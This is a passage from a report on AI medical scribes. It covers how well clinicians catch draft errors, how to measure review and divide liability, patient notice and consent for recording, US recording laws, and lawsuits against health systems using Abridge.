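Testing, monitoring and bias audits still leave some errors in an AI scribe's drafts, and almost every framework relies on the clinician to catch them before signing. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) points out that this safeguard works only if clinicians review the drafts and are good at it. Published studies of AI scribes establish neither, because they mostly measure time and workload. Experiments on similar tasks give a rough idea of how much reviewers miss.

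### Why drafts are hard to check

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

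Unlike someone rating an image, a doctor checking a note from their own visit can compare the draft with memory. But after seeing 12 patients in a morning, the doctor may not remember which one denied chest pain. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. Raka's team adds that writing a note forces a doctor to decide what matters, while a fluent draft is easy to accept quickly.

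Some errors are easy to notice. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, cardiologists report that their Dutch-language scribe turned the heart drug nebivolol into "patient reports no fun". Plausible errors are more dangerous. Fox and colleagues found that two of the three scribes they audited recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said that an examination was impossible, but the note's examination section described the patient's rash.

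An omission leaves no visible error for the clinician to correct. For example, a draft that leaves out a penicillin allergy can read exactly like one for a patient with no allergies.

### How many errors reviewers catch

Physicians in an experiment by Biro and colleagues caught only about a quarter to a third of planted errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). The physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors. Their task differed from checking a scribe's note against a consultation, so these rates are only a rough guide.

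Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, gave three clinicians AI summaries of consultations and hospital records, together with the source text. Working unaided, the clinicians found an average of 50.4% of the omissions, with one finding 70% and another 20%. A doctor checking a summary from memory would probably find fewer. However, an AI model determined what counted as an omission, so some of those the clinicians missed may reflect disagreement about what belonged in the summary.

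Reviewers catch some errors more reliably than others. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, one AI draft described a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed the description, and the least experienced left it in. *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Garbled words may be easier to spot than a language model's mistakes in fluent prose.

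Editing logs are harder to interpret. At UC Davis, as described earlier, some doctors rewrote most of each draft and others changed almost nothing. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians' editing varied widely for the history of the illness but much less for the physical examination. This may be because examination sections are more standardised, but clinicians may also be accepting them without much thought.

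Clinicians can review a draft carefully and still make few edits. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians changed only about 8% of AI-drafted reports but reported no significant time savings, because they still had to verify content they were responsible for. Edits also do not necessarily improve care. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), primary care physicians reviewed notes from simulated consultations, some of them written by an AI system that had interviewed the patient. The physicians often edited the notes, but an independent panel found no significant improvement in the diagnoses or management plans.

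Studies also rarely separate checking from other work on the note. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) summarises a study of 332 physicians in which the average time spent in each note fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes after an AI scribe was introduced. It is unclear from this figure whether doctors spent less time typing or less time thinking.

### The arithmetic of uncaught errors

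If a doctor signs *n* AI-drafted notes a day, a share *p* of the drafts contains a significant error, and the doctor catches a share *c* of those errors, the expected number left in the record each day is

*U* = *n* × *p* × (1 − *c*)

If a doctor reviews 20 draft notes a day, one draft in four contains an error, and the doctor catches 80% of the errors, then five drafts contain an error, the doctor corrects four, and one error reaches the record every day.

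It is realistic to assume that one in four notes contains a failure. Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 24.8% of notes, excluding invented identities and dates, which a linked patient record would normally prevent. Not all of these failures would be clinically significant, and the rate depends heavily on the reviewers' standard. The right-hand column below instead uses the rate from UC Davis, where 5.3% of drafts contained a potentially serious error.

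| Share of errors caught | Significant errors left per day (25% of drafts) | Serious errors left per five-day week (5.3% of drafts) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| 30% | 3.5 | 3.7 |

The experiments above suggest that an 80% catch rate is optimistic for errors that read well. To leave only one significant error a week, the doctor would have to catch 24 out of 25, or 96%. Halving the number of faulty drafts would reduce missed errors as much as raising the catch rate from 80% to 90%, and may be easier than getting doctors to concentrate harder.

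These figures don't subtract the errors doctors would make unaided, but they do show that clinician review can't make up for a poor product.

### What a signature proves

The simplest requirement is a mandatory signature. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* sets a target that 100% of AI-generated notes require a clinician to review them, edit them if necessary and sign off before they enter the record. Hospitals verify this through workflow settings and audit logs. The rule prevents software from filing notes without approval and establishes who approved each one.

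The percentage of notes that doctors sign doesn't show whether anyone read the notes. The log records the same click whether a doctor checks every line or none. A hospital whose software won't file unsigned notes would score 100% every month even if its doctors read nothing. CHAI also suggests keeping a "review-completed flag" for each encounter, which has the same weakness if a click sets it. Its target of zero known clinically significant errors at sign-off can also be met without review, because a doctor who doesn't look for errors won't know of any.

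The time between opening a note and signing it can indicate that a doctor did not read the whole note. A doctor who signs a 400-word note 15 seconds after opening it would have had to read 1,600 words a minute to finish it, several times the normal reading speed. A long interval is only weak evidence that the doctor read the note, since they may have taken a phone call.

The best measure of clinician review is the share of draft errors that clinicians correct, which the hospital can calculate from the monthly expert review. If reviewers find 40 significant errors in the drafts and 12 of them are still in the final notes, clinicians corrected 70%. With only 40 errors, the true rate could be between about 55% and 82%, so a hospital may need to combine several months of results. It should separately count errors that clinicians add while editing.

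### Checklists, transcript links and highlighting

Elsayed proposes checking at least the medicines, problems, plan and key negatives. A checklist like this replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with specific ones, such as "Does the note list the penicillin allergy?"

Fox and colleagues found that language models did little better than chance at scoring a note with one fact removed lower than the complete version. The models did better when they first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked the note for each one. The more cautious version of this method still flagged only 24.6% of notes with an omission, along with 2.7% of complete notes. Doctors also have difficulty noticing what is missing, though they may not respond to a checklist as software does.

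The team's audit also suggests additions to Elsayed's list. Errors clustered in allergies, medicines, patient identity and examinations, and two scribes recorded a treatment as given after the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The checklist should stay short, because a doctor who has to tick ten boxes on each of 20 notes will soon tick them automatically.

Links from the note to the transcript make individual statements faster to verify. Topaz and colleagues mention that Amazon's HealthScribe provides them. A doctor who doubts "denies chest pain" can click on it and see what the patient said. This helps with hallucinations and reversed instructions, but not with omissions, because there is no sentence to click on. The link should also play the audio, because the transcript may be wrong.

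CARE directs clinicians' attention to likely errors by highlighting summary sentences that the source may not support and source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out. With these flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software identified rose from 50.4% to 79.0%, while review time stayed at about 11 minutes.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because an omission counted as identified if the software flagged it, even if the clinician ignored the flag. Clinicians' own detection rose only to 60.3%, a rise that could be due to chance. In an automated check of the edited summaries, editing reduced omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without the flags. All three readers co-authored the study. Fewer than one in five omission flags matched an omission on the AI model's list.

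More precise flags might help. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested a tool that lists possible omissions from AI summaries of hospital stays. At least one of two clinicians considered 56.4% of its top suggestions meaningful, but both considered only 28.4% meaningful. Highlighting can also create false confidence, since a doctor may skim everything the software leaves unmarked. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations of an AI's output don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong answers.

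### Planted errors and time to review

A planted-error test directly measures how well clinicians review drafts. They watch a recorded consultation, then correct a draft note that contains deliberate errors. The hospital should run these tests in a simulation, because an error planted in a real note could reach a patient's record.

Small tests are unreliable for judging individuals. A doctor who catches eight of ten planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from 49% to 94%. Pooled results are more useful, for example for checking whether a new checklist helps or which errors most people miss, but they will probably overstate performance in clinic, since people check more carefully when they know that someone has planted errors.

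Clinicians need time to check notes, whatever method they use. The unaided clinicians in the CARE study spent 8.4 seconds per sentence of source text. At that pace, checking a typical 52-sentence consultation transcript from the study would take about seven minutes, and checking 20 would take nearly two and a half hours. Doctors can't do this for every note, so full comparison with the transcript belongs in the monthly sample. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft, which is still 90 minutes for 20 patients.

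A hospital that wants careful review has to leave time for it in the appointment schedule. This can conflict with its financial goals. CHAI lists a 2.8% rise in weekly visits as a benchmark for productivity, although it also asks hospitals to track how much work review creates. If managers fill the minutes an AI scribe saves with extra patients, doctors will have less time to check each draft.

A practical standard would combine a short checklist for every note, links for doubtful statements, and regular measurement of the correction rate.

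| Part | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Responsible | The treating clinician reviews the note; the clinical director provides time for it; the head of clinical documentation measures the results |
| Measure | The share of significant draft errors corrected, signing times for all notes, and a planted-error test twice a year |
| Threshold | Clinicians correct fewer than 80% of significant errors, or sign more than 2% of notes at over 1,000 words a minute |
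| Action | Check the schedule, template and software within ten working days, then retrain where needed; restrict the scribe if the next review shows no improvement |
| Evidence | The draft and final notes, the times of opening and signing, the checklist and the test results |

The hospital should look at working conditions before blaming individuals. If every doctor in one clinic signs notes in seconds, the most likely cause is the clinic's schedule.

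### Delayed signing

Review should happen while the doctor still remembers the visit, ideally before the next patient comes in. A same-day deadline is reasonable, and CHAI treats a rise in same-day completion as a benefit of scribes. But a deadline can encourage a doctor to sign 20 notes in ten minutes at the end of the day. The hospital should look at signing times within these batches as well as the share of notes that met the deadline.

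If a note is overdue for review, the record should show it as an unreviewed draft so that colleagues who need it know to be careful. The doctor should then check it against the recording or transcript instead of relying on memory. The system should not finalise overdue drafts automatically, because notes would then become final without a doctor checking them.

### Training and the loss of note-writing skill

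Topaz and colleagues recommend teaching clinicians to recognise common errors, verify AI-generated claims and edit systematically, none of which is covered by a demonstration of the app's buttons. Raka's team proposes that trainees also rate their confidence after each planted-error exercise and compare the rating with their score. Trainees who felt sure they had found every error but caught only four out of ten would see their own overconfidence, which a lecture on automation bias might not show them.

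Trainees have the most to gain from scribes. Raka's team cites a study of 8,581 clinicians in which those who adopted a scribe saved an average of 13 minutes in the electronic record per eight hours of scheduled patient care, while resident physicians saved 94. But trainees' inexperience makes it harder for them to notice a wrong diagnosis or a missing question. The inexperienced radiologists' results and the invented splint suggest that trainees need closer supervision.

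Writing notes also teaches doctors to reason. Experienced doctors who rely on an AI scribe may lose some of this skill, which educators call deskilling. Trainees who never write notes may not develop it at all, which is called "never-skilling". Raka's team therefore wants trainees to learn to write notes unaided before they edit AI drafts, and to keep practising with regular "AI-off" exercises. Doctors will also need to write their own notes when the software fails or a patient refuses recording.

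These proposals are sensible but untested. No study has measured whether AI scribes weaken trainees' reasoning or whether the notes trainees sign are accurate. Medical schools have also been slow to respond. Raka's team looked at public information from 25 leading US medical schools in May 2026 and found no curriculum that explicitly covered AI scribes.

### The clinician's freedom not to use a scribe

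Some clinicians don't want an AI scribe. In the UCLA trial, roughly 15% of physicians who received one never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*. A doctor may type faster than they can correct a draft, or may have patients whose speech the software transcribes poorly.

Clinicians should be able to decline the scribe for a single visit or altogether without losing appointment time or facing higher targets, since such penalties would leave them no real choice. A hospital that has paid for the licences and wants notes in one format can require the format without requiring the scribe. If it makes doctors use a tool they judged unsafe, it has a weak case for holding them responsible for that tool.

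### Who is responsible for a missed error

*A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* explains that, by precedent, the clinician is responsible for finalising what enters the record. This makes sense because the clinician was at the visit and may be the only person who can tell that a plausible sentence is false. Clinicians who know they will have to answer for a note also have a reason to read it, and some might stop checking if the vendor took all the blame.

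The opposing view is that the signature makes doctors answer for a design they can't see or control. Some scribes compress audio before transcribing it and discard sound that the software treats as nonessential, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. A doctor reading the draft can't know what the software discarded. When the MHRA confirmed that most scribes are not medical devices, critics objected that the decision relied on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they hadn't been trained to assess. Topaz and colleagues note that Australia's college of surgeons has called for civil liability law to be updated to clarify who is accountable for harm from AI.

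Responsibility for an error in a signed note depends largely on what each party could reasonably have prevented. Suppose an AI scribe omits a penicillin allergy, the doctor signs the note, and a colleague later prescribes penicillin. If the doctor had time to review the note but signed it unread, much of the responsibility is the doctor's. If the hospital booked patients so tightly that nobody could read the drafts, it shares the blame. If the vendor knew that its latest update made the scribe omit allergies and told no one, it should be held responsible for that even though a doctor signed the note.

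The signer should therefore have a duty to review the note with reasonable care, but not to guarantee that it contains no errors. The vendor should be responsible for how often its drafts are wrong, and the deployer for choosing the product and giving clinicians time to check the drafts. Who pays compensation is a separate matter that depends on contracts and local law.

Dividing responsibility this way requires evidence of how each note was made. Patil, Karabacak and colleagues (2026), in *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, call for audit logs and regular quality sampling, but *A Conceptual Model for Ambient AI Adoption* notes that there is no established standard for audit trails of how AI notes are made. If a hospital keeps only the signed note, it can't tell whether the AI scribe left out an allergy or the doctor deleted it.

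## Telling patients and asking their permission

An AI scribe records the patient before there is any draft for a clinician to check, so the patient needs to know about it beforehand. In some places, recording without the patient's agreement is illegal. Telling patients and asking their permission involves four separate things, though one spoken question or one box on a form can seem to cover them all.

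### Notice, recording, data and later uses

| What the hospital needs | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Does the patient know that AI is recording the visit and drafting the note? | The only notice is a poster that the patient never read |
| Consent to recording | Have the people in the room agreed to it, where the law requires that? | The patient says yes, but nobody asks her daughter |
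| A legal basis for processing data | Which law lets the hospital and vendor handle the recording and the note? | The hospital relies on a rule about patient care for something that isn't care |
| Permission for later uses | May anyone use the recording for another purpose? | The vendor trains a model on a recording that the patient allowed only for the note |

NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* names public task and the provision of health care as the likely legal bases under the UK GDPR, the country's data protection law. Neither requires the patient's consent. Doctors' common law duty of confidentiality does require consent, but patients can imply it by continuing with the appointment once they know about the scribe. The guidance doesn't cover research or the training of AI products.

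The two sets of rules also treat a refusal differently. An organisation can sometimes override an objection under the UK GDPR if it has compelling grounds, but under the common law duty, a clinician can't use the scribe if the patient says no.

Later uses of a recording cause trouble because patients are usually told only that it will be used to write the note. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) describes a federal lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent alleges that the vendor, Abridge, used recordings of children's visits to improve its products without proper consent from parents, and that nobody had said the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations.

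Recordings may be used for insurance approvals as well as training. In August 2025, Abridge (2025) announced a partnership with Highmark Health, which owns an insurer and the 14-hospital Allegheny Health Network. The partners plan to use AI to draft notes and, during the conversation, to speed up prior authorisation, an insurer's advance approval of a treatment. A patient who agreed to a recording to help the doctor with paperwork may not expect it to be used in an insurance decision.

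### How willingness changes with the details

In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) studied how clinicians at NYU Langone, a New York health system, asked patients for permission to use an AI scribe. The team invited 34 clinicians from an early pilot, and observed and interviewed the 18 who agreed. It also surveyed 103 patients who said they had had a visit with a scribe, and paid them $30 each for completing the hour-long survey.

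When the survey described the scribe briefly, 84 patients (81.6%) consented, but only 57 (55.3%) did when it added details about the AI features, data storage and the companies involved.

The patients were answering a survey rather than deciding in front of their doctor, and the team didn't randomise the wording, so the true effect could be smaller or larger. The sample was also young (37 on average), English-speaking and highly educated. But another answer suggests that the brief description left out something important. Sixty-one of the 103 patients didn't want the scribe's vendor to have their data, but commercial scribes commonly need to share data with the vendor to work. Since 84 patients accepted the brief description, at least 42 of them, or half, were agreeing to something they didn't want.

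A hospital can raise its consent rate by explaining less, so a high rate is poor evidence that patients made an informed choice. Lawrence and colleagues cite a report from Kaiser Permanente in California, covering more than 2.5 million uses of a scribe, in which fewer than 0.5% of patients refused after seeing a sign or hearing an explanation. In the New York survey, 18.4% declined even after the brief explanation. Kaiser's refusal rate may be lower because patients trust their own doctor more than a hypothetical one, but some patients may also have missed the sign or found it harder to refuse in person.

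Willingness also depends on the subject of the visit. Most of the New York patients (63.1%) said a scribe wouldn't change their behaviour at a routine physical examination, but 35.0% said they would censor themselves about mental health, 40.8% about sexual health and 51.5% about illegal activity. If a patient leaves out a drug habit because of the scribe, the note can match the recording and still mislead the next doctor, and none of the accuracy tests described earlier would detect the omission.

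A small British survey found more reluctance. *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations* (Kathiramalai, Davis and Schaller, 2026) surveyed 55 adults in the waiting room of a fracture clinic in Watford, near London, and analysed the attitudes of the 54 who answered more than the demographic questions. Only six said they understood very well how a scribe works. Twenty-six said they were likely or very likely to opt in, 15 were neutral and 13 were unlikely or very unlikely to do so. Respondents most often said that reassurance about data protection would make them more comfortable.

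Doctors' recommendations had a limited effect in that survey. Nineteen patients said a recommendation would make them more likely to consent, 29 said it would make no difference, and six said it would make them less likely. Eight of the 21 patients aged 60 or over preferred that doctors not use AI at all, compared with four of the 33 younger patients, though the groups are too small to draw much of a conclusion about age.

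### What a notice should contain

Nearly all of Lawrence's patients rated three details as important to their decision: how the audio would be used (99 of 103), where it would go (99) and who could access it (101). Most also wanted to know whether discussing illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. Together with the objections to vendors, these answers suggest that a written notice should state:

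- that software will record the visit, transcribe it and draft a note, which the clinician will check
- the vendor's name, and whether its staff can listen to the recording
- where the recording and transcript go, and when the hospital or vendor deletes them
- every use beyond the note, including training, quality checks and insurance approval
- that a court might order the hospital to hand over a recording it still holds
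- that the patient can refuse, or stop the recording partway through, and what the clinician will do instead.

This is too much to say aloud at every visit, so clinicians need a shorter spoken version. NHS England offers a sample script of about 120 words. In it, the clinician explains that a tool will record the conversation and take notes, that the clinician will review the notes, that the tool makes no decisions about care, and that the recording will be deleted once the notes are right. The clinician then refers the patient to the privacy notice for the rest.

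The sentence NHS England suggests clinicians say to patients omits two of the most important details, that an outside company supplies the tool and that the patient can say no. The guidance requires organisations to tell patients about their right to object but allows them to do so in writing, and a patient who hasn't read the leaflet may think the clinician is informing them rather than asking permission. The promise to delete the recording can also be wrong. The guidance lets organisations keep audio to monitor the tool's accuracy, and a hospital that samples notes each month needs some of that audio. Such a hospital should change the sentence before its clinicians start using it.

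### When to tell patients

Patients need time to consider the details and a reminder of what they agreed to shortly before the recording. Lawrence and colleagues recommend giving information before the visit and again immediately beforehand. A hospital could send the full notice with the appointment confirmation and offer a paper copy to people who don't use its website. It could let patients record a refusal at the same time, so they don't have to raise it with the doctor.

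NHS England requires clinicians to tell patients about the scribe at the start of each session, before it begins listening. NHS England expects that clinicians may eventually stop telling patients who already know the technology, but that would be too soon if most patients understand it as little as the patients in Watford do.

Patients who need an interpreter should get the notice in their own language before the recording starts. When an adult lacks the capacity to decide, NHS England tells clinicians to check whether someone else has legal authority to do so and whether the patient has previously objected to a scribe or similar technology. If neither applies, the clinician has to decide in the patient's best interests. A scribe that mainly saves the doctor typing may be hard to justify on that basis, although the patient could benefit from more of the doctor's attention.

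The subject can also change during a visit. A patient who accepted recording for a sore knee may then mention an abusive partner. Lawrence and colleagues suggest a partial opt-in, which would allow the scribe for routine matters but not, for example, for a mental health assessment. The clinician needs to be able to pause the recording and should offer to do so without waiting to be asked.

### Opt-out or opt-in

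Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that, under the NHS guidance, explicit consent is unnecessary for individual care but transparency is essential. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the National Data Guardian, who advises on the use of patients' information, contributed to the guidance. Lawrence and colleagues instead recommend that patients opt in, separately from the general form on which they consent to treatment.

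Under both opt-in and opt-out consent, the clinician has to tell the patient about the scribe and respect a refusal. The two approaches differ only when a patient says nothing, in which case the recording goes ahead under opt-out but not under opt-in. In the Watford survey, the 15 neutral patients are the most likely to be affected by this difference. The clinic would record 48% of patients if only those who leaned towards the scribe opted in, and 76% if only those who leaned against it opted out.

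One argument for opt-out is that doctors have to write notes anyway and don't ask permission to type or dictate them. Patients who see several clinicians a month could soon stop listening to the question, a problem known as consent fatigue. Asking can also alarm patients, and one doctor in Lawrence's study said the question itself made them suspicious. Nearly a quarter of the Watford patients (13 of 54) said they would rather not be told about the scribe. Under the UK GDPR, consent is valid only if people give it freely, which is hard to guarantee when they depend on the hospital for treatment. Relying on another legal basis, such as public task, avoids treating a pressured "yes" as a free choice.

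Supporters of opt-in can reply that a patient's silence is weak evidence of agreement to something few patients understand. Someone who is in pain, hard of hearing or unfamiliar with the language may not take in the notice, and under opt-out the clinician could still record them. Asking at every visit also lets patients decide based on what they have come to discuss. Two-thirds of the Watford patients wanted to give consent each time. Of these, 24 chose "every time" AI is used and 12 chose "during every visit". Only six patients wanted to consent once for all future visits.

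Patients can feel pressure to agree in the consulting room under both opt-in and opt-out. "Who wants to say no to their doctor to their face?" asked one of the doctors in Lawrence's study. Opt-out is harder on reluctant patients, because they have to interrupt to object instead of answering a question. Some clinicians wanted reception staff to ask instead, though others pointed out that people often agree to forms without reading them. Clinicians also sometimes didn't ask patients when they had a "gut feeling" that the patient wouldn't like the scribe, which left the choice to the doctor.

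The burden on clinicians comes mostly from the explanation, which both approaches require. At an ordinary speaking pace, the NHS wording takes about 50 seconds. For a clinician who sees ten patients a day, that adds up to about eight minutes, or two-fifths of the 21 minutes a day that the scribe saved in the Wisconsin trial. Asking "Is that all right?" adds a few seconds. A full discussion of risks and alternatives would take much longer.

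Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose a compromise. The team interviewed 20 members of patient and family advisory councils at a New Jersey health system and sorted medical AI into three levels:

| Level | What happens | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The hospital publishes that it uses AI, and the patient doesn't have to do anything | Low-risk, reliable tools |
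| Assent | Someone tells the patient about the tool and uses it only if the patient agrees | Intermediate-risk tools that a patient can refuse without added danger |
| Informed consent | The clinician and patient discuss risks, benefits and alternatives | High-risk tools, or intermediate-risk ones where refusal could cause harm |

Stein and colleagues classify AI scribes, like physical examinations, as needing the patient's assent. Scribes record sensitive conversations and can put lasting errors in the medical record, but refusing one shouldn't make care more dangerous, because the doctor can write the note. The researchers argue that requiring full informed consent for every AI tool would be neither justified nor feasible. The council members strongly agreed that patients should be informed about AI (4.48 out of 5) but were close to neutral about a right to opt out (3.33). They were nearly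 all White and mostly graduates with experience of working with hospitals, so other patients may feel differently. The classification of scribes is the researchers' own judgement, though the members' worries about wrong and permanent records support it.

The best rule for now seems to be to give patients a detailed written notice, then ask for their assent at each visit. A doctor could say, "I'd like to record this visit so that another company's software can draft my notes. I can type them instead. Is recording all right with both of you?" That takes about 12 seconds, or two minutes a day for ten patients, and includes both facts missing from the NHS wording. An English hospital could adopt this rule without changing its legal basis, because asking for agreement doesn't commit it to relying on consent under the UK GDPR. Patients who come every week might reasonably agree to a series of visits,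 with a shorter reminder each time.

### Recording laws in the United States

American wiretapping laws, which long predate AI scribes, prohibit some recordings of private conversations. Federal law generally allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, unless the purpose is to commit a crime or another legal wrong. The doctor is a party, so the doctor's consent is normally enough. New York and Ohio follow the same one-party rule, but hospitals can set a stricter one. NYU Langone's policy required verbal consent from each patient.

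California and Pennsylvania require everyone in a conversation to consent to being recorded. Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use* explains that in California both the patient and the clinician generally have to agree before the recording begins. A relative who joins the conversation raises the same issue, since the microphone records that person too. UC San Diego Health asks for written consent once a year and verbal consent from everyone in the room at each visit, according to Briefly's *Does AI belong in the exam room?*. A doctor in a state that requires only one person's consent may have to follow California's rule when treating a patient there by video.

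The grounds for a lawsuit depend on the state's recording law. In California, patients can object to the recording itself. In Ohio, a doctor's consent may make the recording lawful, which could explain why the complaint against Dayton Children's focuses so heavily on what the vendor did afterwards.

### State laws on disclosing AI

Several states have also passed laws about disclosing the use of AI in health care, but most of the rules don't fit scribes well because legislators wrote them with chatbots, automated messages or diagnosis in mind.

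| Law | Main requirement | Coverage of AI scribes |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois, Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) | Before using AI with a recorded or transcribed therapy session, the therapist must explain its use and purpose in writing and obtain consent | Yes, in therapy |
| California, Assembly Bill 3030 (in force since January 2025) | AI-generated messages to patients about clinical matters must carry a disclaimer and explain how to reach a human | Not the note itself; a letter to the patient only if no licensed clinician has read and reviewed it |
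| Texas, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (in force since January 2026) | Providers must disclose AI used in relation to a health service or treatment | Uncertain, because the required disclosure is that the patient is interacting with an AI system |

California's exemption applies only if the clinician reads the letter. A doctor who signs an AI-drafted letter without reading it might therefore owe the patient a disclaimer, although it would be hard to detect that the letter had not been read.

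In a one-party consent state without a disclosure law that covers AI scribes, wiretapping law may allow a doctor to record a patient without telling them. Other privacy laws or professional duties could still forbid it, but a hospital that wants patients' trust shouldn't base its policy on the minimum that wiretapping law requires.

### The case against Sharp HealthCare

In November 2025 a patient, Jose Saucedo, sued Sharp HealthCare, a San Diego health system, in state court. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) describes the complaint. Sharp began using Abridge in April 2025, and Saucedo had an appointment at one of its clinics in July. He says he learned that the appointment had been recorded only when he later read his medical notes.

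The complaint alleges that Abridge automatically added statements to the notes saying that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented", even where nobody had asked them. When Saucedo contacted the clinic, it allegedly apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month.

Saucedo wants damages, corrections to patients' records and an order to stop Sharp using the tool without proper consent. In the complaint, Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. JAM'N 95.7's *A.I. In The Exam Room?* (2026) reports that damages could reach $5,000 per violation, so one violation for each of 100,000 patients would total $500 million. A court could award far less or nothing. The case is a proposed class action, so a judge must decide whether Saucedo can represent the other patients. Sharp has declined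 to comment. EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that the case was still open in April 2026.

EMARKETER also points out that Abridge's website gives clinicians a script for obtaining consent. If the allegations are true, providing the script didn't ensure that clinicians used it.

A similar case followed on 8 April 2026, when three patients sued Sutter Health and MemorialCare, two other Californian health systems that use Abridge, in federal court. The patients allege in their *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) that neither system obtained meaningful, informed consent before recording visits and transmitting the conversations. The law firm Alston & Bird stresses that the suit targets the recording itself as well as the later use of data, so promising to keep the recording secure wouldn't answer it. The plaintiffs also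 rely on the federal Wiretap Act. Since the doctors presumably consented, that claim may depend on the exception for recordings made for a wrongful purpose.

### The case against Allegheny Health Network

*Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reported on 5 November 2026 that a class action had recently begun in Pittsburgh over Allegheny Health Network's use of Abridge. The suit mainly alleges that health-care providers' use of the AI violates Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. The case is at an early stage, and the allegations remain unproven.

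In an earlier ruling under the same law, in February 2026, a federal judge in Pennsylvania dismissed a suit against Penn Highlands Healthcare over analytics software on its website. Inside Class Actions' *Pennsylvania Court Dismisses WESCA Suit Alleging Use of Analytics Tools Against Health* (2026) explains that the plaintiffs hadn't specified what they did on the site. A patient suing over a scribe may find it easier to give specifics, because they can name the date and subject of a visit. But patients can't sue over a recording they never learned about, and Saucedo found out about his only because his note mentioned it.

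### A consent record that means something

A consent sentence that software adds to every note doesn't show whether the patient agreed or was never asked. The scribe should therefore stay off until a person enters, in a field that starts blank, that everyone in the room has agreed. The per-encounter record should include this entry, the time, the name of the person who asked and the version of the notice the patient received.

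A clinician can still click "agreed" without asking the patient. The recording can't fully confirm that the clinician asked, because in states where everyone being recorded must consent, the clinician has to ask before starting it. Clinicians could repeat the patient's answer once the recording starts, but the hospital should also check with patients that they were asked.

| Part | Example requirement |
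|---|---|
| Responsible | The deployer's privacy lead keeps the notice accurate; the clinician confirms agreement before recording |
| Measure | Every three months, collect 200 replies from recorded patients on whether anyone asked them first and whether they knew they could refuse; compare the replies with the consent entries |
| Threshold | More than 5% say nobody asked, more than 10% didn't know they could refuse, or the software made any consent entry by itself |
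| Action | Correct false entries and contact those patients within five working days; disable automatic entries at once; suspend the scribe in any clinic where staff repeatedly fail to ask |
| Evidence | Each version of the notice, the consent entries, the survey results and the corrections |

Some patients will forget that a doctor asked them, so a threshold of zero would produce constant false alarms. The survey should go out within a day or two, in the patient's preferred language. Someone outside the clinic should run it so that patients don't feel they are reporting on their own doctor.

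The hospital also has to ask again when the facts change. If a patient agreed in January to a recording that the vendor would delete after a month, and in June the vendor starts keeping recordings for a year, the January agreement doesn't cover a visit in June.

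## Refusal, alternatives and access to the record

Asking patients for permission to record means little unless the clinic can accommodate a refusal. A patient may refuse before the visit, stop the recording partway through, or object after reading the note.

### Refusing before, during and after a visit

Clinicians usually control the recording. In the pilot that *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology* describes, they started and stopped it with a button in a phone app. A patient who wants it off has to rely on the clinician to press the button, unless reception can block the scribe in advance. A workable procedure might look like this:

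| When the patient objects | Who switches the scribe off | Audio already captured | How the choice is remembered | How the note gets written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the visit | Reception blocks it for that patient | None | As a standing refusal, until the patient changes it | Typing, dictation or a human scribe |
| During the visit | The clinician, at once, showing the patient the screen | The patient chooses whether to delete it | With the time of the stop; staff ask afresh next time | The clinician writes the rest and checks any draft of the first part |
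| After the visit | Reception, for future visits | The hospital has the vendor delete it, unless a dispute or the law requires keeping it | As a standing refusal, if the patient wants one | The clinician rechecks the signed note and corrects it if necessary |

The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians to stop recording immediately when a patient withdraws consent and to write in the chart whether the patient agreed or declined. It gives no instructions for audio recorded before the withdrawal. Many patients in Lawrence's New York study had questions about withdrawing consent later, according to HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self censor* (2026).

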